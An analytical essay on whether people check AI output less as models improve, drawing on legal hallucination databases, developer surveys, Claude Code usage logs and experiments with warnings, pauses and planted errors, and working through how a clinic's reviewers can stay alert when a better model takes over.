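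In the stable safe outcome, users have stopped checking, and the penalty alone keeps developers from making unsafe AI. The game imposes this penalty on unsafe developers whether or not the user has checked, an optimistic assumption about regulators. Checking matters most when penalties are weak. In simulations where the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety, low-cost checking still led developers to make safe AI. When a check cost an eighth of what users gain from safe AI, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. When it cost a quarter, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and users gave up on AI.

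Those simulations also suggest that a small minority of users who check can protect everyone. A developer earns 3.5 per round from safe AI. Unsafe AI earns 3.9 per round from a user who never checks, but an average of 0.39 over ten rounds from one who checks at the start and then leaves. If everyone begins by using the AI, developers earn more from unsafe AI only when more than about 89% of users never check, so it is enough for about 11% to check. But checking lowers a user's own payoff, and those who never check get the same safe AI, so each person who checks has a reason to stop.

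Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error instead of copying others. Safe development then continued even when checking was more burdensome, mainly because some users kept checking occasionally.

This game is simplified, and in practice an invented reference is usually an accident. But the developer chooses how much to spend on preventing such accidents, and will have less reason to spend it if customers can't tell the difference. The game also assumes that a check always reveals whether the AI is safe. If checks miss half the errors, as with the new model in the worked example, careless developers would keep their customers for longer, and more than 11% of users would have to keep checking.

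## Do people in everyday use check AI less as it gets better?

Lawyers have unusually strong reasons to check what AI gives them. The two lawyers who cited cases invented by ChatGPT received a $5,000 fine in 2023. If looking up a case costs a lawyer $10 of her time, and citing an invented one would bring her the same fine, then by the rule in the previous section she should look up any case with more than a 0.2% chance of being invented. Yet more than three years after that fine, lawyers still cite invented cases in their filings.

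### Invented cases in court

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he naively expected the 2023 story to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such mistakes, *AI Hallucination Cases*. With a few exceptions, he includes a decision only if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on made-up material. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the total at 2,334 in late November 2026.

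The number of cases may have peaked. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools.

The recent figures will probably rise, though. The four quarters total 1,390 cases, which leaves 944 from before 2026, but the database held only 690 in mid-December 2025. Charlotin probably added most of the other 254 later. In Scientific American's May 2026 article *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, he spoke of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter. His count for the first quarter is now well above that.

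Even a real decline wouldn't show that people check more. The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

cases = N × e × m × r

Here N is the number of citations that people take from AI, e is the share that are invented, m is the share of invented citations that nobody catches before filing, and r is the share of uncaught ones that lead to a recorded decision. Only m reflects checking, but the database shows only the product of all four.

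Suppose that between the first and third quarters N rose by 20%, e halved and r stayed the same. If people had checked as carefully as before, the count would have fallen by 40%, from 462 to about 277. It fell only to 376, so m must have risen by about 36%. If people caught half of the invented citations in the first quarter, they caught only about a third in the third quarter. These assumptions are invented to show how checking could get worse while the count falls.

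N is very likely growing. In a survey cited in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But r may be falling, because some errors have become harder for courts to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court as saying that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. A lawyer who only checks whether a case exists will also miss these errors.

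Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes, and many of them may never have heard of the 2023 fine. The database also leaves out anybody who learned to check, since a fake citation that a lawyer catches in time never reaches a judge. It shows that experience sometimes fails to make people careful, but not how often. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent, promised not to do it again, and then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence.

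### What programmers say about trust

Programmers find out sooner than lawyers whether AI was right, because bad code often fails when they run it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students in San Diego as they worked with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that writes and explains code. About half had never used it. In an 80-minute class, an instructor demonstrated Copilot, including some of its mistakes, and the students tried it on a small task. They then had ten days to use Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

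The researchers asked after each stage whether the students' trust had changed.

| | Trust rose | No change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the class | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| After the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

Longer use of GitHub Copilot seems to have divided the students more than it lowered their trust. Trust fell for about twice as many students after the project as after the class, but even then slightly more students reported a rise than a fall (28 against 26). Average agreement with the statement "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.96 out of 5 before the class to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project, although neither change was statistically significant.

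Seeing errors did not always lower trust. After the project, 54% of the students whose trust had fallen mentioned incorrect code. But 26% of those whose trust rose after the class also mentioned Copilot's incorrect output. During the class, students' agreement that they knew what Copilot would do next rose from 2.59 to 3.58, so some may have found Copilot easier to trust once they could anticipate its mistakes. Some students whose trust rose after the project also said Copilot needs a competent programmer to do parts of the work.

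Shah and colleagues measured only attitudes, so we don't know whether the students reviewed Copilot's code more carefully by the end. The study also had no comparison group, and an instructor who teaches a tool in class implicitly recommends it.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys many more people. In its surveys, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *A look back before we look forward*, 2026). Over the same year, the share who trusted the accuracy of AI output fell from 43% to 33% (The Decoder, *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*), and the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46% (The Letter Two, *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises*, 2025).

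If better models simply made people more trusting, we would expect the opposite. Sceptical newcomers could have lowered the figure without anyone changing their mind, but probably not by this much. If only people who use AI were asked the trust question, newcomers made up about a fifth of those who answered it in 2025. Even if none of them trusted AI and everyone else answered as before, the figure would still have been about 34%.

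That calculation assumes that the two surveys reached similar people, which is uncertain. Our World in Data notes that respondents are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the survey. The 2026 survey is even harder to compare. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports 30,903 responses, down from nearly 50,000 the year before, and its question about AI use now mentions agents and covers only use at work.

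Developers can use AI more while trusting it less. The Decoder reports that most spend more time than they expected fixing AI-generated code, which they often find "almost right, but not quite". They have to notice errors to fix them, so they must be checking some of the code. But a low trust rating doesn't show how much they check, or whether they check more than they used to.

### Approving and interrupting an AI agent

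Usage logs come closer to showing what people do. Claude Code is an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs code on a user's computer. When Anthropic studied its use in early 2026, users had to approve each action by default, but they could let actions go ahead automatically. They could also interrupt the agent while it worked.

New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Measuring agent autonomy*, jc-aiwiki's summary of Anthropic's report, puts the figure at over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions and reports that the interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

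Experienced users therefore look both less careful and more careful than new ones. This is partly because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they let the agent run on its own, they can stop it midway only by interrupting. The extra interruptions may replace refusals without stopping more bad actions in total.

Users who were barely reading approval requests may not have lost much by giving them up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of requests, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. But if 3 in 100 actions were harmful, a careful reviewer who refused exactly those would also approve 97%. Someone who refused 3 in 100 at random would have the same approval rate but catch only 3% of the harmful actions. The approval rate roughly measures how readily users approve actions,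 not how well they distinguish harmful ones from safe ones.

Anthropic says its automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The company has an interest in that conclusion, though it may well be right. Because automatic mode is now the default on several plans, a rise in automatic approval will be weaker evidence of what users have chosen. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's report as reposted by The Greek Courier, acknowledges that even under the old default, part of the shift toward automatic approval may have come from people adjusting the settings to their preferences as they got to know the product.

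Whether users who switch to automatic approval but interrupt more often are less vigilant depends on what the agent is doing. If it is editing a file that the programmer can restore, letting it finish and then testing the program may work better than approving forty small edits one by one. Approval logs don't record whether she runs those tests. If the agent is about to delete a database or send an email, an interruption can easily come too late, so automatic approval removes the main check against a mistake.

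People seem to recognise this difference, at least when asked. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 students give an AI agent five everyday tasks. The students were happy to let it search a folder or plan a schedule. When it had to email a professor, they rated their wish for it to ask first at an average of 4.65 out of 5, and their trust dropped to 3.10. Checking whether an assignment was ready to submit had higher stakes, but the students did not react the same way, apparently because they could verify the result.

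However, the students gave these ratings in a single 45-minute session, and someone who wants to approve every email may stop reading them after the first hundred. The students also objected mainly to actions they had not authorised, and were often willing to tolerate imperfect output. Someone with that kind of caution could block an unwanted email but still miss a false statement in one they wanted to send.

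The closest thing to a direct record of people stepping in less as AI improves comes from Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026).

A better agent also gives people less to correct, so the 39% fall in interventions may not mean that staff became less watchful. If the success rate rose from 30% to 60%, failures fell by 43%, and staff may have been about as watchful as before. If it rose from 10% to 20%, failures fell by only 11%, and staff were probably letting a larger share of them pass. Even if we knew the actual success rates, the comparison would be rough, because the intervention figure is an average over all sessions, including easy ones.

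Anthropic's data show little sign that users suddenly start watching less when a new model arrives. Claude Code's longest stretches of work, the top one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. According to jc-aiwiki, this growth was smooth across model releases, whereas we would expect jumps if each release led users to stop watching. The typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. But these times depend on the agent and the task as well as the user, and a long stretch doesn't show that nobody was watching.

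New and experienced users may also have differed from the start, because people with 750 sessions liked Claude Code enough to keep using it, while many of those it disappointed will have left. To rule this out, researchers would need to follow the same people over time. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but that averages fewer than two sessions per person.

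### What other users say about checking

Much of the evidence on how people check AI outside programming is self-reported. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across false information in the answers. Asked how such experiences affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a large one.

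The survey itself caused some of that loss of trust, because it included an example of a false answer. One participant, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

Of the respondents, 38% said they always verify what the AI tells them, 51% said it depends on the situation, and 11% said they never do. Some of those who said they always verify also said they relied uncritically on AI summaries. They may have answered sincerely, since someone who looks up every surprising fact can believe she checks everything without thinking of a summary as something to check.

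Small differences in wording can also make similar results look different. Ryser and colleagues cite a 2025 study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. It is fairer to compare that figure with the 62% who check only sometimes (51%) or never (11%) than with the 11% alone, because people who check only sometimes also rely on unchecked output sometimes. Compared this way, the two results nearly agree. But each study covers only one point in time, so neither can show whether people now check less than they used to.

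In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) asked students and staff at a German university the same questions three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, while people became less confident that they could verify its answers to harder problems. On the most complex problem, 47.8% of the answers were correct, and people's belief in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points.

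This is at most a hint that use can grow faster than checking. The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom joined or left during the study, and there was no control group. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests and describe the results as exploratory. Lower confidence also doesn't necessarily mean less checking, and it could even be progress if people had learned how hard the answers were to verify.

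People may also skip checks for reasons that have little to do with the AI. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If that is common, a new manager could affect how often workers check AI output more than a new model would.

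### Why trends cannot settle the matter

Between 2023 and 2026, models improved, many more people began using them, users gave them new kinds of work, and AI errors became news. Any of these changes could affect how much people check AI output, so a trend in checking over this period reflects their combined effects.

A change in what people use AI for can make checking appear to decline when nobody has become less careful. Suppose users always check half of the AI's answers to research questions and a tenth of its edits to their own writing. If research makes up half of their requests, they check 30% of all answers. If they later use AI for so much more editing that research falls to a quarter of requests, they check only 20%. Conversely, people who give a better model riskier work may check the same share of its answers overall while checking less on every kind of task.

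Separating the effect of experience from the effect of better models is harder, because three quantities are tied together:

experience = today's date − date of first use

When researchers follow the same people for two years, the models change as the people gain experience. Comparing people on a single day can keep the model the same for everyone, but the experienced users are also the early adopters, who may be more technical, more enthusiastic or in different jobs.

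Asking people how many AI errors they have noticed doesn't solve this. Careful people check more and therefore notice more errors, so checking and noticing errors would be correlated even if noticing errors didn't change anyone's behavior.

### A comparison that could help

Researchers could learn more by observing long-time and new AI users as they start using the same new model. In the first week after its release, each person might get 20 references from the model, two of which the researchers had replaced with fake ones. A library catalogue would be one click away, and the researchers would record which references people looked up, without mentioning that any might be wrong. They would repeat the test six weeks later.

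If long-standing users looked up more references at first, that would be some evidence that their wariness had carried over. If the difference had gone six weeks later, the researchers would also need to check which references people had stopped looking up. They would have become more discerning if they had stopped looking up only the sound ones, but just less wary if they had stopped looking up any at all.

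The two groups would still differ in more than experience, since matching them by job and technical skill would remove only the differences researchers thought to measure. A better version would recruit only newcomers and randomly assign half of them to use an older, less reliable model for a month before switching to the new one, while the other half used the new model from the start. Any lasting difference in checking would then come from the model they started with. If 40% of one group and 25% of the other looked up a particular invented reference, the study would need about 150 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

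A developer could run a related test on real users by giving a new model to a random half of them a month before the rest. Both halves would have the same mix of experience and read the same news about AI errors, so any difference in how much they checked that month would be due to the new model. The developer would have to measure checks, such as opening a cited source, and make sure that a drop in checks didn't simply reflect the new model citing fewer sources.

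## How can human overseers stay alert when a more capable model takes over?

Some people check AI output as part of their job, such as doctors who confirm an AI's reading of an X-ray or senior programmers who approve AI-written code. Their employers can train and test them, which nobody does for the student with her references. But most of what these reviewers know about AI errors comes from the model they have been reviewing, so a change of model can make them worse at catching errors without anyone noticing.

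### A clinic changes its model

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 X-rays a month for a clinic, and doctors review every reading. The old model misreads 100 of them, and 80 of those errors are missed fractures in a hand or wrist. The doctors know about this weakness and catch 90% of the missed fractures, but only 40% of the other 20 errors. In total they catch 80 errors and miss 20.

The new model gets only 20 readings wrong. Four are missed hand or wrist fractures, and the other 16 are errors that the doctors haven't learned to expect. If the doctors catch each type at the same rate as before, they will catch about 10 errors and miss about 10. Patients are better off than they were, but the doctors now catch half of the errors instead of four-fifths, even though they are just as careful.

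The clinic's manager sees 10 corrections in that month's records. If she assumes that the doctors still catch 80% of errors, she will estimate that they missed only 2 or 3, when the true number is 10. The clinic may not discover a missed fracture until the patient returns in pain weeks later, so she won't be able to spot her mistake from the first month's records.

The doctors may also relax. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, announcing an update raised people's trust in an AI, and a month with 10 corrections feels uneventful after months with 80. If the doctors caught only 10% of unexpected errors instead of 40%, they would miss about 15 errors and correct about 5. The manager might then take the drop in corrections as further evidence that the model is reliable.

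### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. High-risk systems include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and AI in some regulated products. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

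These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, it postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. An AI that reads X-rays is probably part of a medical device, so the later date would probably apply to a clinic in the EU.

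Article 14 does not mention updates, though a provider (the company that supplies the system) could reasonably interpret it as calling for new information when a new model has different limitations. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act relies too heavily on providers to deal adequately with causes of automation bias that lie in a system's design and context of use. It also points out that a duty to make people aware of a bias is hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether the clinic's doctors received a leaflet about automation bias, but it is harder to check whether they are aware of the bias, and awareness may not change what they do.

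### Warnings

Warning people that an AI can be wrong takes little effort and works to some extent. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such messages in three experiments with 616 people in total. Participants imagined being clinicians who diagnosed a made-up disease by judging whether a tissue sample contained more dark cells or more light ones. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was right on 50 of them and wrong on the other 10, which all had the same 60–40 split between the two colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

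The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
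| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI help at any point | 4% | 6% |

The task in the last row was easy, since people working alone misclassified only 4% of these samples. People who had both the AI's advice and a warning about it misclassified 32%. In that experiment, the warning made no reliable difference while the AI was on.

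Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still made people less likely to repeat the AI's errors when they later worked alone, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. In the third experiment, the warned group's later error rate did not differ reliably from that of people who had never had the AI's help, but it did not differ reliably from the unwarned group's either.

The same warning reduced errors while the AI was on by about 13 percentage points in the second experiment and 3 in the third. Chance could explain the difference, because individuals varied so much that the third result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 15 points to an increase of about 9. An average that gives more weight to the more precise result is a reduction of roughly 9 points. That is a worthwhile improvement from a one-paragraph message, but most of the errors remain.

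Vicente and Matute also recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy. People who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made fewer errors than those who read that 80% were correct, but the difference was not statistically significant. A clinic can safely follow this advice but shouldn't expect much benefit from it.

Most participants in the third experiment already knew that the AI made mistakes. More than 80% of those who used it said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%. Many still followed its wrong advice. This is a bad sign for a law that relies on awareness, but Article 14 concerns people's awareness of their own tendency to over-rely on AI, which these warnings didn't mention.

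Warnings seem to cause little false suspicion, at least on easy material. In the first experiment, people who read about the AI's errors did about as well as the others on samples that the AI got right. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of answers written by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on a scale from 1 to 5. Some answers were true, some contained a subtle invention (seen from space, the sun is pale violet) and some a blatant one (it is neon green). A warning beside each answer lowered the average rating from 3.29 to 3.13 for subtle inventions and from 2.56 to 2.30 for blatant ones, while ratings of true answers stayed at about 4.0. The warning therefore improved discernment only slightly, and people who saw it still rated subtle inventions above the midpoint of the scale on average.

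A warning can also fail because people already trust the AI with the task. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both kinds of task. Those warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning did not significantly increase verification on the mathematics problems, where it remained low. Some students said they already trusted the AI's mathematics, and some blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines.

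The students who trusted the AI's mathematics may have been partly right, because a warning written for one model can be out of date for the next. If the clinic's screens still show a notice about hand and wrist fractures a year after the new model arrived, the doctors will find the notice nearly always wrong, and they may stop reading notices altogether.

A warning can also lower people's trust in AI without making them less likely to be misled. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, two experiments with 1,223 people tested a message meant to make readers warier of AI-generated information. The message reduced their general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article. Correcting the article's false claims afterwards did reduce its influence, but only the warning and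 correction together eliminated it. A doctor might likewise benefit more from being told that a specific recent reading was wrong than from another general warning.

Scientific American also describes work at the Wharton School in which people earned money for correct answers and learned after each task whether they had been right. They still deferred to a faulty AI, but less often.

### Practice with the old model's errors

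In the life-support simulation, seeing the aid fail made operators more careful than a warning did. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes similar training for AI users in general. It draws on inoculation theory, the idea that practice in resisting weak versions of a misleading argument helps people resist stronger ones later. It cites a large field experiment that ran 90-second videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube ads. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content, at a cost of about five cents per view.

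The most relevant finding it cites for a clinic about to change models is from a 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, in which the resistance extended to arguments that the training hadn't covered. If the same were true of AI errors, drills based on the old model's mistakes would prepare doctors for the new one's. But the comparison is doubtful, because arguments against the same belief have much in common, while practice at spotting wrist fractures teaches a doctor little about cracked ribs. The operators in the simulation became more careful about the function that had failed, but showed little sign of becoming more careful about the aid's other function.

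Suppose drills on hands and wrists raised the clinic doctors' catch rate for those errors from 90% to 100%. The doctors would have caught 8 more errors a month with the old model, but they would catch less than one more with the new model, which makes only 4 such errors a month. If drills on other kinds of error raised the catch rate for those from 40% to 60%, the doctors would catch about 3 more of the new model's errors each month.

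Before it switches, the clinic could run the new model on 1,000 old X-rays with diagnoses that later tests confirmed, and build the practice drill from the 20 or so that the model misreads. The main risk is that the developer may have trained the new model on some of the same images, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) similarly argues that users should learn to fit their checking to each tool's known failures on each kind of task, because checking everything equally wastes time and teaches them little. But such lessons can quickly become outdated. The course teaches students to look up every reference because chatbots write references from memory and get 30% to 50% of the details wrong, but that reason doesn't apply to chatbots that search the literature.

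### Pauses, planted errors and boosters

Reviewers can be made to pause before accepting an AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with people answering 30 school science questions, with about 30 people in each group. After each question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one group, anyone whose rating was above 8 had to wait ten seconds on the next question between seeing the AI's answer and giving their own. The pauses made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers and improved their final decisions.

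If the clinic imposed the same pause on every X-ray, the doctors would lose about 2.8 hours a month, and they might resent it. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises earlier work in which making people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced over-reliance but left them less satisfied.

Another of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments suggests that such measures work better when they aren't used all the time. The AI gave reasons why its own answer might be wrong, such as another diagnosis that fit the symptoms. People accepted its wrong answers 10% to 23% less often when it gave these reasons only at moments of high trust. Giving them every time helped less. With an AI that overstated its confidence, highly trusting users who always saw the reasons did worse than those who never saw them.

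Estimates of trust based on participants' behaviour were not accurate enough, so Srinivasan and Thomason had to ask participants about their trust after every question. Few doctors would put up with that. The clinic could more easily use pauses for the first few weeks after each change of model and then drop them. However, a ten-second pause will help a doctor only if she would recognise the error on a second look, and she is least prepared to recognise the new model's errors.

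Planted errors address a different problem, which is that reviewers of a good model rarely see a mistake. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. The clinic could add 20 wrong readings a month to the 1,000 real ones and reveal each planted error as soon as the doctor has accepted or rejected it. This would double the number of errors the doctors encounter and give the manager a direct measure of the share they catch, which her records lack.

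If a review takes two minutes, 20 planted readings a month would take the doctors only 40 minutes, but measuring their catch rate would be slow. If they caught 10 of the first 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Narrowing that to within 10 percentage points either way would take about 100 planted errors, or five months, and by then the clinic might have another new model. The clinic would also have to make sure that no planted reading affected a patient's treatment.

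The planted errors need to resemble the new model's. If the clinic reuses the old model's missed wrist fractures, the doctors will catch 90% of them, which will falsely reassure the manager again. Doctors who see twice as many errors will probably also become more likely to object to correct readings.

A booster session repeats a warning or a drill some weeks later. In three months the clinic's doctors will see nearly 3,000 correct readings from the new model, which could make them relax even if they forget nothing. A one-hour booster each quarter could remind them of the errors that testing has found in the meantime. This is inferred from other settings, not from a trial of boosters for people who review AI, so the clinic should measure what share of the model's errors its doctors catch before and after the first session.

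### Tests, notices and records

Warnings, drills and boosters depend on what the doctors remember. An organisation can also adopt rules that take effect whenever the model changes, even if nobody remembers why they were needed.

One such rule would be to retest reviewers on each new version before they approve its work alone. The test could mix the new model's incorrect readings of the archived X-rays with its correct ones. Doctors who know they are being tested will be more alert than usual, so they will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would in ordinary work. The test would still show which errors they can't recognise even when they are trying.

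The test should include some X-rays without the AI's reading, so that the clinic can find out whether its doctors are losing the skill to read them alone. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, argues that people who routinely hand work to an AI may lose the competence they need to check it. The risk is greatest when checking takes nearly as much skill as doing the work, as with a long proof, and small when a quick and limited check exists. The paper cites a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students. Those with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did better in practice than students who never had the tutor, but worse in a later exam taken without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of answers did not do worse in the exam. These students were learning a skill for the first time, so doctors who already have one may lose it more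 slowly.

In other fields, people often learn about a new version of a system only from a notice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because its driver-assistance controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent out a software update with more prominent alerts. Drivers could read a summary of the changes but needed no training or certificate, and videos suggest that the instructions were easy to ignore. The paper recommends standards for what users must understand about a system, and rules that organisations revise whenever the technology changes.

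Experts need such standards too. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the system in 2016 and admitted he had become so comfortable that he missed exits while reading emails.

A notice that says only that the new model is more accurate may do more harm than no notice, because it encourages people to relax. The clinic's doctors need to know which kinds of errors are now most common. A useful notice might say that on 1,000 old X-rays the new model missed 4 hand or wrist fractures instead of 80, and that 9 of its other 16 errors were missed rib fractures. The clinic may have to write the notice itself, since many developers don't document changes in how their models behave.

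The third rule is to keep dated records of who checked what. *Verified, not generated* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) explains why a label alone is not enough. It studied a first-year economics course at a British university, where a lecturer used AI to produce podcasts, study guides and answers to common questions. A teaching assistant checked everything against the course materials before students saw it with the label "AI-generated and academically verified". The teaching assistant estimated that producing and checking each week's set took about half an hour in total.

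Dang and Nguyen's notes from interviews with 36 students suggest the label persuaded students because of the person behind it. One student said, "I don't trust an AI. But I do trust my GTA" (graduate teaching assistant). Another listened for mistakes until she noticed the label, then relaxed. A third said the label made him more critical because he could stop asking whether the material was right and ask deeper questions about it.

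Relaxing was reasonable while the assistant was checking the material. But Dang and Nguyen warn that people can go on feeling reassured by a label after the checking behind it has become superficial. This could happen if the material grows faster than the time available to check it, or if an update changes the kind of output the model produces. They propose recording what was checked, by whom and when. They base their argument on automation research rather than their own data, since the course used the label for only five weeks and the checking never lapsed.

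When models change, the record should also include the model's version. Suppose the clinic's screens show "validated" beside every reading because two doctors compared 1,000 of the old model's readings with confirmed diagnoses in March. If the record includes the version they tested, the software can remove the word on the day the new model arrives. Otherwise, "validated" will stay on the screen, and the doctors will reasonably assume that somebody has checked the new model. Recording the version takes a few seconds, far less time than any of the other measures.

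### The cost of overruling a better model

Most of these measures make reviewers readier to object, and wrong objections do more damage as the model improves. With the old model, the clinic's doctors corrected 80 errors a month. Their reviews therefore did more good than harm as long as they wrongly overruled fewer than 80 of its 900 correct readings, or about 9%. With the new model, they correct only 10 errors, so they can afford to wrongly overrule only 10 of 980 correct readings, or about 1%. In general, if all errors are equally harmful, review improves the results when

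f < e × h / (1 − e)

where e is the AI's error rate, h is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f is the share of its correct answers that they wrongly overrule.

One per cent is a demanding standard. The experts who reviewed an AI's assessments of teaching videos in *EduPanel* wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ones. If the doctors overruled the new model's correct readings at that rate, their review would raise the number of wrong readings from 20 to 108. With the old model, it would have raised the number only from 100 to 110.

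The limit is less strict if the errors the doctors catch do more harm than the ones they introduce. If missing a fracture does ten times as much harm as putting a healthy wrist in a splint, and the AI's errors are all missed fractures, the doctors can wrongly overrule up to about 10% of its correct readings before their reviews do more harm than good.

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with 20 doctors shows that distrust can lead people to reject good advice. The doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms and then saw an AI's diagnosis. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, they rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise. But when their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when they trusted it less.

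This is only indirect evidence about overruling a better model, because the AI was right 71% of the time and the doctors were right 74% of the time without its help. The researchers also didn't assign trust at random, so doctors may have rejected more advice when their trust was low partly because they had just watched the AI fail, or because they were surer of their own diagnoses. But if doctors reject two-thirds of the correct advice from an AI about as accurate as they are when they distrust it, people who remember an older model's mistakes could easily respond the same way to its better successor.

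Explanations can reduce the problem. For both the science questions and the diagnoses, Srinivasan and Thomason had the AI justify its answer whenever a participant's trust was low. People then rejected correct answers 13% to 31% less often, and the accuracy of their final decisions rose by 10% to 19%. Justifying every answer was less effective and made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate, so explanations can't replace checking either.

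If a doctor disagrees with the AI, the clinic could also have a second doctor read the X-ray without seeing either opinion, so that the first doctor's objection doesn't settle the matter. The AI Act requires something similar when AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

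If the doctors caught half of the new model's errors and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct readings, the clinic would need 108 second readings a month, or nine hours of work at five minutes each. A doctor could then act on a doubt even if it might turn out to be mistaken. The second readings would also show how often the doctors object wrongly, but they would not reveal AI errors that the first doctor missed. To estimate those, the clinic would still need planted errors or X-rays with confirmed diagnoses.
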